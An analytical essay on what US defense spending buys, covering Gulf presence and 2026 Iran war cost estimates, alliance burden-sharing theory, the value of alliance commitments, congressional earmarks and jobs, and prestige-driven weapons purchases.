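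Congress's past behavior is only a rough test. In 1992 Hall found that each additional million barrels a day of US oil imports was associated with a $2.67 billion increase in yearly defense spending two years later, in 1982 dollars. Delucchi and Murphy estimate that this would be about $60 billion a year at the import levels of the mid-2000s. But oil imports were the only explanatory variable in Hall's model, and Delucchi and Murphy acknowledge that the relationship could be spurious.

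Congress might also keep the budget the same and send the forces elsewhere. Roger Stern, an economic geographer, argued that the Gulf mission had diverted US forces from the western Pacific, where he thought China was a far greater long-term threat. Moving a carrier from the Gulf to the Pacific would improve the Pacific's defense without changing the budget. The Gulf mission would then have left the country with less protection elsewhere, a loss that no estimate of budget savings can measure.

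Stern's own total is much larger than the others. According to TIME, he put the cost of the US military presence in the Gulf at $6.8 trillion from 1976 to 2007, an average of about $210 billion a year. That is more than twice Delucchi and Murphy's highest figure for 2004, which already includes the cost of expected wars. He thought most of the money was wasted. He argued that Iran and its neighbors have little reason to block the strait because they need to sell their oil, and that exporters who felt threatened would build pipelines around it.

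### What the 2026 war cost

The war with Iran has since tested both Stern's argument and the peacetime estimates. The United States and Israel began striking Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran responded with missiles, drones and attacks on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about 20 million barrels of oil a day. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum in June, but the agreement collapsed within weeks (John 2026, *The Iran war has cost U.S. households nearly $2,000 each*). The fighting continues, and the Jerusalem Post's *Strait of Hormuz fighting hits highest level since summer* reports that the United States has lost 69 drones since the war began.

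The Pentagon's latest count puts the cost of the Iran war at $47.1 billion, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran war has cost Pentagon more than $47B* (2026). Munitions account for nearly $30 billion of that, combat flights for $7.6 billion and the naval blockade of Iran for $1.5 billion. Roll Call's *Iran war has cost $38 billion and counting, CBO says* (2026) gives earlier figures from CBO and the Pentagon's inspector general. In June, CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* gave a range that included damage to bases.

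| Estimate | Period, from February 28 | $ billions | Base repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general* | To late June | 33.4 | Left out |
| CSIS | To June | 34–42 | 4.0–9.4 |
| CBO | Through July | 38 | Left out |
| Pentagon | To October | 47.1 | Left out |

*Includes State Department costs.

These estimates are fairly close because they all focus on costs that the war added. The administration's request for extra money is a worse guide to those costs. It included $67.1 billion for the Pentagon, but CBO judged that nearly 37 percent of that had no direct connection to the war, including money for National Guard deployments in American cities.

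Estimates of the war's cost face the same problem of shared forces. CSIS puts the cost of the military's faster pace of operations at $0.75 billion, because Congress had already paid for the crews, ships and aircraft. It assumes that operating costs for the units involved rose by 10 percent during the 39 days of active combat, and by less before and after. Semler's *Iran War cost methodology, 120-day edition* instead starts with the full cost of operating each unit, such as more than $4 million a week for each of 15 destroyers, and raises it to reflect wartime conditions. Its estimate for operations is $28.5 billion, 38 times the CSIS figure.

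Either method can work, but its result can't be safely added to every peacetime estimate. Adding Semler's figure to Ravenal's peacetime cost may count the same destroyers twice. If the CSIS figure is added to the Pentagon's old peacetime count instead, the total leaves out most of the destroyers' cost, because the Pentagon's count excludes ships that also serve other regions and the CSIS figure excludes costs already in the peacetime budget.

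The war's direct cost so far is well below Delucchi and Murphy's allowance. A $47 billion war every five years would average $9.4 billion a year, compared with their low estimate of $15 billion. The final cost will be higher. CBO expected the fighting to cost another $2 billion to $3 billion a month, and most of the counts omit base repairs. CSIS estimates that long-term care for veterans could add $12 billion over 30 years.

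The losses outside the military budget are much larger. John cites an estimate by Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics that the war had cost US households $265 billion by October, mostly through higher energy and transportation costs. That figure includes a share of the military spending, so adding the two totals would double-count that share. If a peacetime force costing $50 billion a year had no other benefits, it would have to prevent a loss of this size about once every five years to break even. A longer or more complete closure of the strait would do more damage and lower the required rate.

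The war weakens Stern's claim that oil exporters have too much to lose to interfere with the strait. Pipelines have also helped less than he expected. Iran struck a pumping station on Saudi Arabia's main route around Hormuz, and the economist Gilbert Metcalf told Fortune that even sending 10 million barrels a day around the strait might barely lower prices. But Iran acted after the United States and Israel had attacked it, so the war doesn't show that Iran would have blocked shipping in peacetime if US forces had been absent. The two carrier strike groups in the region when the war began didn't keep the strait safe for tankers.

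The use of munitions is the clearest evidence against the Pentagon's 1991 position that shared programs would cost the same without the Gulf. Two regions can share a destroyer if they need it at different times, but a missile fired at Iran can't be used anywhere else. Roll Call reports CBO's estimate that the United States has used between half and two-thirds of its missile defense interceptors since June 2025, when it first struck Iran. Replacing them will probably take at least five years, and until then fewer will be available for a war with China over Taiwan.

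## What do alliance commitments add to the budget, and what do they return?

The United States prepares for wars in particular regions largely because it has promised to defend countries there. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors a smaller US military role abroad, counts treaty commitments to at least 51 countries with more than 1.4 billion people. Keeping these promises involves joint costs, because forces that protect an ally usually protect Americans too. Other governments also pay for some of the protection, and they base their spending partly on what the United States spends.

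### Why the largest ally pays the most

*An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) treats deterrence as a public good. A force that deters an attack on the alliance makes every member safer, including those that paid nothing, and protecting one more member costs little extra.

They imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose that a unit of defense costs $1 billion and that, on their own, Big would buy ten units and Little four (the numbers are invented). If they form an alliance and keep spending as before, all 14 units protect both countries. But Big doesn't think the last four are worth their cost, so it cuts back until the two countries have ten between them. Little wanted only four, so it has no reason to buy any, and Big ends up paying for everything.

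The alliance also buys too little. If an eleventh unit is worth $0.9 billion to Big and $0.3 billion to Little, they would gain by buying it together, but neither will buy it alone.

Real alliances should be less lopsided. Free protection leaves a small country with more money, and it may spend some of that on defense. In an all-out war, it may not cut its defense spending at all. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 even as the United States mobilized. But in peacetime, the theory predicts that larger allies will spend a larger share of their income on defense.

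Olson and Zeckhauser used 1964 data from 14 NATO members to test whether countries with larger economies spent a larger share of them on defense. The rank correlation between the two was 0.49, where 1 would mean that the rankings matched exactly and 0 that they were unrelated. The United States, the largest economy, spent 9.0 percent, and Luxembourg, the smallest, spent 1.7 percent. Portugal was a large exception. It had the second-smallest economy but spent the second-highest share, 7.7 percent, while fighting an independence movement in Angola, a conflict unrelated to NATO.

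Costs that NATO members split by agreed percentages, such as those of common pipelines and supply depots, followed the opposite pattern, with smaller countries tending to pay a larger share of their income (a rank correlation of −0.54). That fits the theory, because a country that pays only a few percent of each pipeline's cost has less reason to limit its contribution. But the facilities were all in continental Europe and brought money to their host countries, which could also explain the pattern.

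If the theory is right, the US budget understates what deterrence is worth to the alliance as a whole, because each government stops spending when the next dollar is no longer worth it to that government. The theory also implies that US spending replaces some allied spending. According to a 2025 newsletter from RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US military, West Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan tended to raise their own defense spending in response to limited US withdrawals in the 1960s and 1970s. South Korea also started a nuclear weapons program, which it later gave up under US pressure.

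### When spending also brings private benefits

The public-good model leaves out military spending that serves only the country that pays for it, such as Portugal's spending on its war in Angola. The economists Jacques van Ypersele de Strihou, in 1967, and Todd Sandler, in 1977, treated military spending as a source of joint products, some shared with allies and some private to the spending country.

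In a simple version, each dollar that a country spends produces *α* units of shared deterrence and *β* units of private benefit. If the country values one more unit of deterrence at *v* dollars and one more unit of private benefit at *w* dollars, it keeps spending until

*αv* + *βw* = 1.

This is the earlier condition for the last dollar of a budget, with the benefits grouped by who receives them. When allies spend more, the country gets more deterrence for free, so *v* falls. It gets no private benefit from their spending, so *w* needn't change. If *β* is zero, the model reduces to Olson and Zeckhauser's. If *α* is zero, allied spending doesn't substitute for a country's own, so the country can't free-ride.

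*On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond* (Sandler and Murdoch, 2000) gives examples of military forces that benefit the whole alliance and forces that benefit a single member. A submarine with nuclear missiles provides mostly shared deterrence. British troops in the Falkland Islands benefited only Britain, and Greece and Turkey, both NATO members, built up forces on Cyprus against each other. Conventional forces in Europe fall in between. They help deter an attack on the whole alliance, but an army guarding one stretch of border can't guard another at the same time.

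Geography therefore affects what a new ally costs. Sandler and Murdoch imagine three square countries in a row, each of which would pay 1 to defend each of its four sides. Separately they would pay 12, but as allies they would defend only the eight outer sides and save 4. A country that fills a gap between allies can make the whole alliance cheaper to defend, while one with a long exposed border can make it more expensive.

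Under the joint-product model, free riding should vary with strategy. Until 1966, NATO relied mainly on the threat of US nuclear retaliation, which protected all members at once, and studies of that period found that larger economies carried disproportionate burdens. In 1967 NATO adopted "flexible response," which meant meeting a conventional attack with conventional forces first. That gave each ally more reason to maintain its own army. From then until 1980, the correlation between economic size and defense burden was statistically significant only in 1973. It rose a little in the early 1980s without becoming significant, and Sandler and Murdoch found no significant correlation in any year from 1988 to 1999.

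They also compared each ally's share of NATO's military spending with its share of the benefits, which they estimated by averaging its shares of NATO's income, population and exposed borders. In 1990, for example, France paid 8.45 percent of the cost and received 6.39 percent of the benefits, while the Netherlands paid 1.47 percent and received 1.54 percent. They found no significant mismatch across the alliance in any year of the 1990s. Earlier studies of selected years between 1965 and 1990 had found a significant mismatch only in 1985, during the Reagan buildup. These results support the model less than they may seem to, because the three measures of benefit are weighted equally for lack of a better method, and a test on 15 countries can easily miss a real difference.

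Free riding is also hard to find outside NATO. *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances* (Alley 2021) examined 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and found little evidence that members with a small share of the alliance's income free-ride. Olson and Zeckhauser's prediction fits early NATO well but seems to be a poor general rule.

NATO's current spending target will make it harder to test the theory that smaller allies free-ride on larger ones. In June 2025 the allies agreed to spend 5 percent of national income on defense and security by 2035, with 3.5 percent for core military needs and 1.5 percent for related items such as infrastructure. If every member met the target exactly, larger allies would no longer spend a greater share of their income than smaller ones, even if deterrence were a pure public good, because the agreement would have overridden the incentive to free-ride.

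The simple model also predicts that the United States will spend less as its allies spend more, but the administration has asked for a 44 percent increase in 2027. Rising threats or private benefits could explain the request, but it is still a reason not to assume that each extra dollar of allied spending reduces the US budget by a dollar.

### The price of one more commitment

In *Budget Breaker?*, Alley and Fuhrmann (2022) used a statistical model of US defense spending from 1947 to 2019 to estimate how the budget changed with the number of US alliance commitments. They found that one new commitment adds between $11 billion and $21 billion.

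Multiplying this estimate by the number of commitments shows whether it could be an average. The table uses Defense Priorities' count of 51 countries and a RAND study's count of 68.

| Number of commitments | At $11 billion each | At $21 billion each |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | $561 billion | $1,071 billion |
| 68 | $748 billion | $1,428 billion |

The estimate can't plausibly be an average, because three of the four totals exceed the roughly $700 billion that the United States spent on defense in 2019, the last year in the model. The smallest total would leave about $140 billion for nuclear weapons, defending US territory and everything else the country would want without allies.

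It could still be a marginal cost, if recent commitments cost much more than earlier ones. But sharing forces among commitments should make later ones cost less. Olson and Zeckhauser thought that once NATO was defending France and West Germany, the extra cost of defending Belgium was negligible. Seven countries joined NATO in 2004, which by Alley and Fuhrmann's estimate would have added $77 billion to $147 billion to the US budget. The budget did grow in those years, but the United States was also fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan.

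It is hard to isolate the effect of alliances on military spending by studying one country over time. The data cover only 73 years, and commitments tend to come in clusters. The United States gained 11 allies at once when it helped found NATO in 1949, and its military spending soared after the Korean War began the next year. Fear of the Soviet Union contributed to both. A statistical model can adjust for some measures of danger, but it can't easily separate the cost of a commitment from the cost of the threat that prompted it. Alley and Fuhrmann's result is therefore better evidence that budgets and commitments grow together than it is an estimate of what the country would save by dropping one ally.

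A single figure also hides large differences between commitments. CSIS notes that US obligations to most of Latin America under the Rio Treaty mean little today, whereas guarantees to NATO members, South Korea, Japan and the Philippines strongly affect the size of the force. The cost of defending a weak and exposed ally also depends on how large a force is needed to deter an attack. The Cato Institute's *Uncle Sucker* argues that US policymakers have long assumed a small "tripwire" force is enough, because an attack on it would draw the United States into the war. If newer research is right to doubt this, defending such allies requires larger forces and costs more than it appears to.

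### What withdrawal would save

Another approach is to design a military with fewer commitments and estimate its cost. MIT political scientist Barry Posen did this in his 2014 book *Restraint*. Under his plan, the United States would end its defense commitments in Europe, withdraw its forces from South Korea and give up its commitment to Taiwan. He estimated that the remaining force would cost 2.5 percent of national income, though he didn't itemize the figure.

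In *Estimating the Value of Overseas Security Commitments*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Egel, Grissom and colleagues (2016) calculated what Posen's plan would save. It would have cut the basic defense budget from 3.2 percent of national income to 2.5 percent. With national income at $18 trillion, the saving would have been $126 billion a year, or 22 percent of the budget. The plan would bring home slightly more than 80 percent of the troops abroad and end 52 of the 68 formal commitments on the study's list, so the saving comes to about $2.4 billion per commitment dropped. Alley and Fuhrmann's lowest estimate per commitment is more than four times as high.

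The saving from ending alliance commitments depends mostly on whether Congress also cuts the forces. Other RAND studies found that closing every overseas base without reducing personnel would save only $9 billion a year, because the government would still pay and house the troops at home. Analysts at the Cato Institute estimated that a plan similar to Posen's would save $40 billion. As in the studies of the Persian Gulf, a large saving requires Congress to shrink forces that could also serve elsewhere.

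### Whether alliances pay for themselves through trade

Egel and colleagues also asked what the country would lose. For 177 countries from 1955 to 2004, they compared US trade with each country to the number of US troops and security treaties that the country and its region had five years earlier. They adjusted for the size and wealth of each economy, lasting differences between countries and worldwide changes from year to year.

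From this they estimated that halving both troops and treaties would reduce US trade in goods outside North America by 18 percent, or $450 billion a year. They assumed that trade in services would fall in proportion, which raised the loss to $577 billion. They also assumed that each lost dollar of trade would lower national income by 85 cents, so income would fall by $490 billion. The 85 cents comes from a study of trade and income across countries, which also produced an estimate of $1.97. Using that estimate would have made the loss of income more than $1.1 trillion.

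| Change in US policy | Budget saving, $ billions a year | Effect on national income, $ billions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Close all overseas bases, keep all personnel | 9 | +9 |
| Cato analysts' plan | 40 | +44 |
| Posen's plan, a cut of about 80% | 126 | +139 |
| Cut troops abroad and treaties by 50% | Not estimated | −490 |

The gains in the last column are slightly larger than most of the savings because Egel and colleagues assumed that lower taxes would help the economy and that lower military spending wouldn't hurt it.

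The $126 billion in savings is for an 80 percent cut in overseas security commitments, but the $577 billion in lost trade is for a 50 percent cut. Mastro (2025) attributed both figures to an 80 percent cut in testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. RAND's *Economic Benefits of U.S. Overseas Security Commitments Appear to Outweigh Costs* (2016) explains that nobody could estimate the trade losses from an 80 percent cut with confidence because it is so far outside historical experience. The mismatch doesn't favor RAND's conclusion, since a 50 percent cut would presumably save less than $126 billion.

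The trade estimate has a more serious problem because the United States may make commitments to countries with which it already expects to trade more. Egel and colleagues call this possibility their main analytical challenge, and using commitments from five years earlier doesn't rule it out.

The results for different kinds of treaties also give little evidence that promises of defense increase trade. Halving economic security treaties, which cover finance and military equipment, reduced estimated trade in goods by $500 billion. Halving security guarantees increased it by $129 billion, though this was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The United States could stop promising to fight for a country and still sell it weapons, which means much of the estimated loss might not occur if an alliance ended.

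The estimate might also leave out the largest economic return. Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2022), in *Does the U.S. Economy Benefit from U.S. Alliances and Forward Military Presence?*, list preventing conflicts that disrupt trade and investment as one way alliances could benefit the economy. If alliances prevented a third world war after 1955, the estimate could not measure that benefit, because the data contain no such war to compare with the years of peace. Egel and colleagues looked for an effect on civil conflicts and found none.

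If the trade estimate is right, alliance commitments that return $490 billion a year and cost less than $139 billion would be worth keeping even if they never prevented a war. We then couldn't infer from spending on these commitments any minimum amount the country would pay to avoid a war.

### Whose lives to count

Protecting allies adds to the defense budget, and their safety is part of what the budget buys. A price per life that includes the full cost of protecting allies but only the American lives saved will be too high if the government also cares about the allies' people.

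Suppose that the last $10 billion of the US budget lowers the yearly chance of a war by 1 in 10,000, and that the war would kill one million Americans and nine million people in allied countries. On average, the money saves 100 American and 900 allied lives a year. The price is $100 million per life if only Americans count and $10 million if everyone counts equally. If the government gives an allied life a tenth of the weight of an American one, the money saves the equivalent of 190 American lives, at about $53 million each. We can't work out which price the government accepts from the budget alone, because the budget doesn't show how much weight it gives allied lives.

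The treaty allies have more than four times the population of the United States. If a war killed the same share of people in the United States and every allied country, counting allied lives would multiply the number of lives saved by at least five and divide the cost per life by the same factor. The difference could be far larger for a war confined to the Korean peninsula, because most of the dead would be Koreans.

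Defending allies also protects Americans, so an estimate that counts only American lives can't simply subtract the cost of alliances. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that a country loses when an ally falls, because the enemy becomes stronger. Allies also provide bases close to likely wars. In NATO's 1999 air campaign against Serbia, the United States flew most of the missions, almost entirely from bases in partner countries.

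A guarantee can also put Americans in danger by drawing the country into a war it could have avoided. Suppose a guarantee saves an average of 900 allied lives a year by deterring an attack, but the risk of having to fight adds an average of 20 American deaths a year. No dollar value placed on an American life could then justify the guarantee, although a country that cares about its allies might still reasonably keep the promise.

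A cost estimate that includes allied lives should also include allied spending. If the United States pays $60 billion and its allies pay $40 billion for a joint defense that saves 10,000 lives a year, the average cost is $10 million per life. Dividing only the US share by all the lives gives $6 million, which is too low.

How much protection the last dollar of US spending buys depends on how allies would react to a US cut. In the example with 1,000 lives, suppose that allies would replace 40 percent of the lost protection. The last $10 billion of US spending then saves only 600 lives a year, and the price per life saved rises from $10 million to about $17 million. If European governments meet NATO's new target of 5 percent of GDP, the last US dollar will probably reduce danger less than it does now, and an unchanged US budget will imply a higher price per life even if Americans' values stay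 the same.

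## How much of the budget buys jobs, industry and prestige?

A social cost-benefit analysis treats the wages paid under a military contract mostly as a cost, because the workers could have been making something else. Suppose a factory wins a $100 million order for helicopters that are worth $60 million to national security. Without the order, its workers and suppliers would have made other things worth $99 million, so the order leaves the country $39 million worse off.

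For the representative of the factory's district, the order can be worthwhile even if the helicopters never fly. If all 435 congressional districts pay equal taxes, this one contributes about $230,000 to the order. If the order raises its residents' earnings by $1 million, the district gains more than it pays.

Someone judging whether a defense budget is worthwhile can give little weight to the jobs it supports, at least when unemployment is low. But someone who treats the budget as revealed preference, meaning evidence of what legislators wanted, has to subtract what they were willing to pay for jobs before inferring what they would pay to prevent a catastrophe.

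### Money the Pentagon didn't request

Local interests are easiest to see in the money that Congress adds to the Pentagon's request. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counted 1,090 additions for weapons and research in the 2026 defense appropriations act, worth nearly $34 billion. Congress provided $839.2 billion in all, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), so the additions made up about 4 percent. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *The Rising Cost of Backdoor Earmarks in the Pentagon Budget* describes how the group checks each addition against thousands of pages of Pentagon justifications to see whether the department had requested any money for that project. The department had requested none for three quarters of the 2026 additions, which received roughly half of the added money.

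Some of the additions do respond to military requests. Each year the services send Congress lists of "unfunded priorities" that didn't make the budget. Nearly 90 percent of the additions matched nothing on those lists, according to Roll Call's *Hill added $34 billion in unrequested defense program funds* (2026). The ones that match tend to be expensive. In the House and Senate drafts of the 2026 act, they made up 3 percent of the additions but 18 percent of the cost. The Senate Appropriations Committee also lists $7.5 billion for needs that the administration raised after submitting its request, including $1.9 billion for attack submarines. The $34 billion probably includes some of that money.

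An unrequested project can also turn out to be useful. The Predator, the first US combat drone, began as an addition by Congress. The 2026 act included roughly $1 billion, which the Army hadn't requested, to turn a shrinking depot in Kentucky into a factory for munitions propellant. Mitch McConnell, the Kentucky senator who chairs the Senate's defense spending panel, publicized his role in getting the money. The project brings jobs to his state, but it may also look farsighted now that the war with Iran has used up so many munitions. Roll Call's *Hill added $100 billion-plus since 2022 on unrequested weapons* (2025) reports that Congress's audit agency and the Pentagon's inspector general both confirmed they hadn't assessed how many of the additions overall led to useful weapons.

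The Pentagon's own request isn't based purely on security needs either. According to Econlib, the Air Force tried for years to eliminate funding for the A-10, an attack plane that performed well in supporting ground troops, because a plane that helps the other services brings the Air Force few bureaucratic benefits. If Congress had restored money for the A-10, this method would have counted that money as an addition to the request, even though it might have bought more protection than spending on the plane the Air Force preferred.

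Local interests also raise total spending by less than the additions suggest. The 2026 act exceeded the request by only $8.4 billion, so appropriators must have covered at least $25 billion of the additions by cutting other items. Some of the cuts fell on accounts that keep forces ready to fight. For 2027, House appropriators proposed $9.2 billion less than the Pentagon wanted for buying weapons and $2.2 billion more for research, according to Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026). Local interests may therefore reduce the protection that each dollar buys more than they increase total spending.

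The additions understate the influence of jobs in one respect, because they exclude everything the Pentagon requested. A service that wants votes for a bomber has a good reason to welcome suppliers in many states, but if the bomber was in the Pentagon's request, the money for those suppliers would not count as an addition.

Press releases and campaign contributions show that legislators gain from particular projects, but not that these gains change their votes. Susan Collins of Maine, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, took credit for the $282.5 million that the Senate's draft included for upgrading a fighter engine made partly in her state. People and committees connected to the manufacturer's parent company had given her campaigns $65,649 over six years. Collins says the country needs the engines to counter its adversaries, and she might support them even if they were made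 elsewhere. A more informative study would compare the same legislators' votes before and after redistricting added a base or weapons plant to their districts or removed one.

### Jobs per million dollars

*The Employment Impacts of Cuts to Federal Spending* (Peltier, 2025) compares how many jobs different kinds of spending support. The paper is part of Brown University's Costs of War project, which is critical of US military spending. It uses an input-output model, a table of what each industry buys from every other, built from 2023 national data. The job count for a tank purchase includes the workers who build the tank and those who make the steel and other supplies.

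| Type of spending | Jobs per $1 million | Spending per job |
|---|---|---|
| Federal defense | 4.83 | $207,000 |
| Weapons and military vehicles | 5.15 | $194,000 |
| Solar power | 5.97 | $168,000 |
| Wind power | 6.45 | $155,000 |
| Infrastructure | 7.49 | $134,000 |
| Energy-saving renovations | 7.90 | $127,000 |
| Healthcare | 8.87 | $113,000 |
| Education | 13.16 | $76,000 |

Peltier attributes the differences to three causes: defense spends more of its money on equipment and less on labor, more of the money goes abroad, and pay differs between industries. The differences in pay complicate the comparison, because a program that hires two people at $50,000 each supports twice as many jobs as one that hires a single person at $100,000, for the same total pay. The model also leaves out jobs created when workers spend their wages, which may put better-paid industries at a disadvantage.

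Peltier concludes that moving money from the military to other programs would raise total employment. That is plausible when unemployment is high. When it is low, a school that adds teachers mostly hires people who already had jobs, and the model doesn't subtract the jobs they leave.

The comparison is more useful as evidence about motives. If Congress wanted only to create as many jobs as possible, it would choose almost anything over defense. Jobs may still influence the defense budget, because a legislator with a shipyard in the district can't easily redirect the yard's contract money to a school, and colleagues who would vote for a submarine might not vote for the school.

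Legislators also have more to lose from a cut than some advocates of cuts suggest. *De-Militarizing the Federal Budget and Recalibrating the Labor Market*, from PERI at the University of Massachusetts, proposes moving about $100 billion a year, a tenth of the military budget, mainly to clean energy and infrastructure. It argues that the savings could come from waste, and that in the worst case the department would lose 70,226 people, or 2.5 percent of its workforce. PERI gets the 2.5 percent by multiplying the 10 percent cut by personnel's 25 percent share of the budget, but the result is the personnel savings as a share of the whole budget. A 10 percent cut to every account would remove about 10 percent of the workforce, or 280,000 people. Peltier's average implies a loss of about 480,000 jobs when contractors and suppliers are included. New programs might create more jobs than that, but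 often in other districts.

Industrial capacity is harder to classify than jobs. Liang and Flatoff report $9.6 billion in 2026 for the new class of missile submarines and another $1.4 billion for the industrial base that supports it. In *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*, the House Appropriations Committee praises its 2027 bill for rebuilding the industrial capacity needed to sustain the future force. If the shipyards need the $1.4 billion to finish the submarines, that money is part of the cost of nuclear deterrence, and treating it as a separate benefit would understate that cost. The capacity is a separate output only to the extent that Congress would pay for it even if the submarines didn't need it.

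### Benefits to the wider economy

Other economic effects of military spending would count as benefits even in a social analysis. Strain (2025) argues for several of them in *The Economic Benefits of a Strong US Military*, a version of the AEI chapter that described cheaper shipping.

One is technology. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky military research at universities and companies, contributed to the internet, weather satellites and small GPS receivers. Strain cites evidence that military research increases private research rather than merely hiring scientists away from private firms. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen compared industries across wealthy countries over time and also examined individual French firms. They estimated that 10 percent more government money for defense research leads to 5 percent more privately funded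 research. By their estimate, the $3 billion that the US government spent on aerospace research in 2002 led firms to spend another $1.9 billion of their own.

The benefit is whatever the research was worth beyond the $1.9 billion that firms paid for it. If it was worth 50 percent more than it cost (an invented figure), the gain was $0.95 billion, or 32 percent of the government's spending. At the same rate, the $209.4 billion for military research in 2026 would bring a gain of about $66 billion, or 7 percent of the whole budget. That estimate may be too high, because much of the account goes toward developing and testing particular weapons. But it leaves out direct civilian uses of the government's own research, such as the internet, which could be worth far more. Strain describes the measured effect on economic growth as modest and says the country shouldn't fund defense research for the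 sake of its commercial uses.

Strain also argues that the leading military power can borrow more cheaply. The evidence comes from Carolin Pflueger and Pierre Yared, who studied interest rates when one country replaced another as the leading military power. Britain borrowed more cheaply than the United States before the First World War and less cheaply afterward. The Netherlands lost its advantage over Britain after French armies invaded in 1795. Two cases are too few to separate the effect of military strength from everything else that changed. The American economy was also overtaking Britain's, and lenders have good reason to avoid a country that has just been conquered.

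Military dominance could save taxpayers a lot even if it lowers interest rates only slightly. PERI puts the government's yearly interest costs at more than $1 trillion. If those costs would be 5 percent higher without dominance, it saves taxpayers about $50 billion a year. But the savings are partly a transfer, since Americans who own government bonds receive less interest.

In a recession, creating jobs is itself a social benefit. If many of the helicopter workers would otherwise have been unemployed, the alternative would have been worth only $50 million instead of $99 million, and the same order would leave the country $10 million better off. Strain recommends using defense spending this way in severe downturns by buying early what the department would need later anyway. This changes the timing of purchases more than the total, so it explains little of the budget in an ordinary year.

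The Nation (2024) objects that arguments like these leave out what else the money could have bought, such as housing, education or public health. It agrees that military spending helped end the Great Depression, but says other spending could have done the same. This is a good reason not to choose defense for its economic effects, but it doesn't make those effects worthless.

### How to recognize a purchase made for prestige

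Prestige can't be counted the way jobs can, so researchers look for purchases that security doesn't explain well. According to *Reassessing Why States Build or Forgo Nuclear Weapons* (2021), the dominant view was that countries build nuclear weapons for security until Scott Sagan offered alternative models in 1996. Scholars have since proposed prestige and domestic politics as explanations.

The political scientist Barry O'Neill develops the prestige explanation in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Nuclear Weapons and Clear Lines*. In his account, a country has a reputation for an achievement if others believe the country has accomplished it, and prestige if they also believe that everyone else believes this. Prestige is easier to gain when the achievement has a clear public threshold, like exploding a nuclear weapon, than when it comes by small degrees, like raising literacy. O'Neill searched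 historical studies for achievements that brought countries prestige and found many with such a threshold, including aircraft carriers, nuclear submarines, supersonic airliners and being first to climb Everest.

O'Neill says that India and Pakistan sought prestige from their bombs and that Britain and France kept most of their arsenals after the Cold War partly for status. He argues that India faced no realistic threat to its existence and became less safe when Pakistan built a bomb in response. Prestige probably played a part, but the security motive seems stronger than he allows. China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb two years later.

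Lilach Gilady's book *The Price of Prestige* applies Thorstein Veblen's idea of conspicuous consumption to governments. A Veblen good is one that people want more as its price rises, because owning it shows that they can afford it. The University of Toronto's summary of the book gives the example of costly weapons that a country doesn't need and can't maintain. Jessica Trisko Darden, reviewing the book for the Independent Institute, writes that the three largest contributors of troops to UN peacekeeping were Canada, Finland and Austria in 1990, but Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Rwanda by 2018. By her account, Gilady argues that the richer countries lost interest because peacekeeping had become too cheap to confer status. Darden finds the theory valuable but says it doesn't explain why some countries seek prestige and others don't, or why Brazil, for example, has bought an aircraft carrier in recent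 years and Argentina hasn't.

Together these theories suggest several ways to tell the two motives apart.

| What to observe | If the motive is security | If the motive is prestige |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between equally capable weapons | The country buys the cheaper one | It may pay more for the famous one |
| Number bought | It depends on the threat | The first brings most of the benefit |
| Crews, training and spare parts | The country pays for enough to fight | It neglects them after the purchase |
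| Timing | Spending follows a growing threat | Spending follows a public humiliation |
| Poorer countries acquire the same weapon | Demand changes only if they are a threat | Demand falls because owning it is less exclusive |

Only the price comparison could put a dollar value on prestige. *Veblen Effects in a Theory of Conspicuous Consumption* (Bagwell and Bernheim, 1996) models a market where cheap brands sell at cost, while luxury brands that are no better sell for more to people who want to advertise their wealth. The difference in price is what those buyers pay for status. The same subtraction would work for a carrier or a stealth bomber if it had a cheaper equivalent, but such weapons rarely do. Even then, a government might be paying some of the difference to keep a domestic factory open.

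Thailand's aircraft carrier illustrates the test of upkeep. It helped with disaster relief after the 2004 tsunami and the floods of 2010–11, but otherwise sailed about one day a month for training, and most of its helicopters served elsewhere, according to StrategyPage's *Naval Air* (2015). This suggests Thailand bought the ship for prestige, although the navy may have wanted to use it and run out of money, since a financial crisis struck just as the ship arrived in 1997. American carriers pass the test easily because the Navy sends them to war.

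The timing of spending increases is also weak evidence of whether they buy prestige or security. In a dissertation, Barnhart (2013) finds that countries are more willing to pay for prestige after a public humiliation, and that a dominant country will match the spending of a humiliated rival that is close to it in influence. One of Barnhart's examples is the Cold War race for nuclear parity. But a lost war or a failed confrontation also reveals military weakness, which would justify more spending on security. The clearest evidence of a prestige motive would come from spending increases after humiliations that left the danger unchanged.

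Prestige can also make a country more secure. In Barnhart's account, humiliated countries seek prestige because they fear losing influence, and a country that everyone considers powerful may face fewer challenges. An analyst who subtracts the full value of such prestige from a defense budget would therefore remove part of the deterrence they are trying to measure.

For the United States, O'Neill's theory implies that one more submarine or bomber squadron adds little prestige, because the country crossed those thresholds decades ago. New kinds of forces and new records might still add some. When President Trump announced the Space Force in 2018, he said it would be good for jobs and "great for the psyche of our country," according to Darden's review. His statement is unusually direct evidence of both motives, but not of how much he would have spent on either.

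### Whether any study yields a percentage

Together, these studies show that some of the budget buys jobs, industry or prestige, but none gives a defensible percentage.

The $34 billion in additions, 3.4 percent of the total 2026 budget, is the closest figure to an estimate. The true share could be higher, because requested programs also bring jobs, or lower, because some of the additions improve security. A minimum would count only items with almost no connection to war. According to House Appropriations Committee Democrats, the 2026 act includes $1.3 billion for medical research projects chosen by Congress, on cancer and other diseases as well as service-related injuries. Even if all of it were unrelated to defense, it would be about 0.1 percent of the budget.

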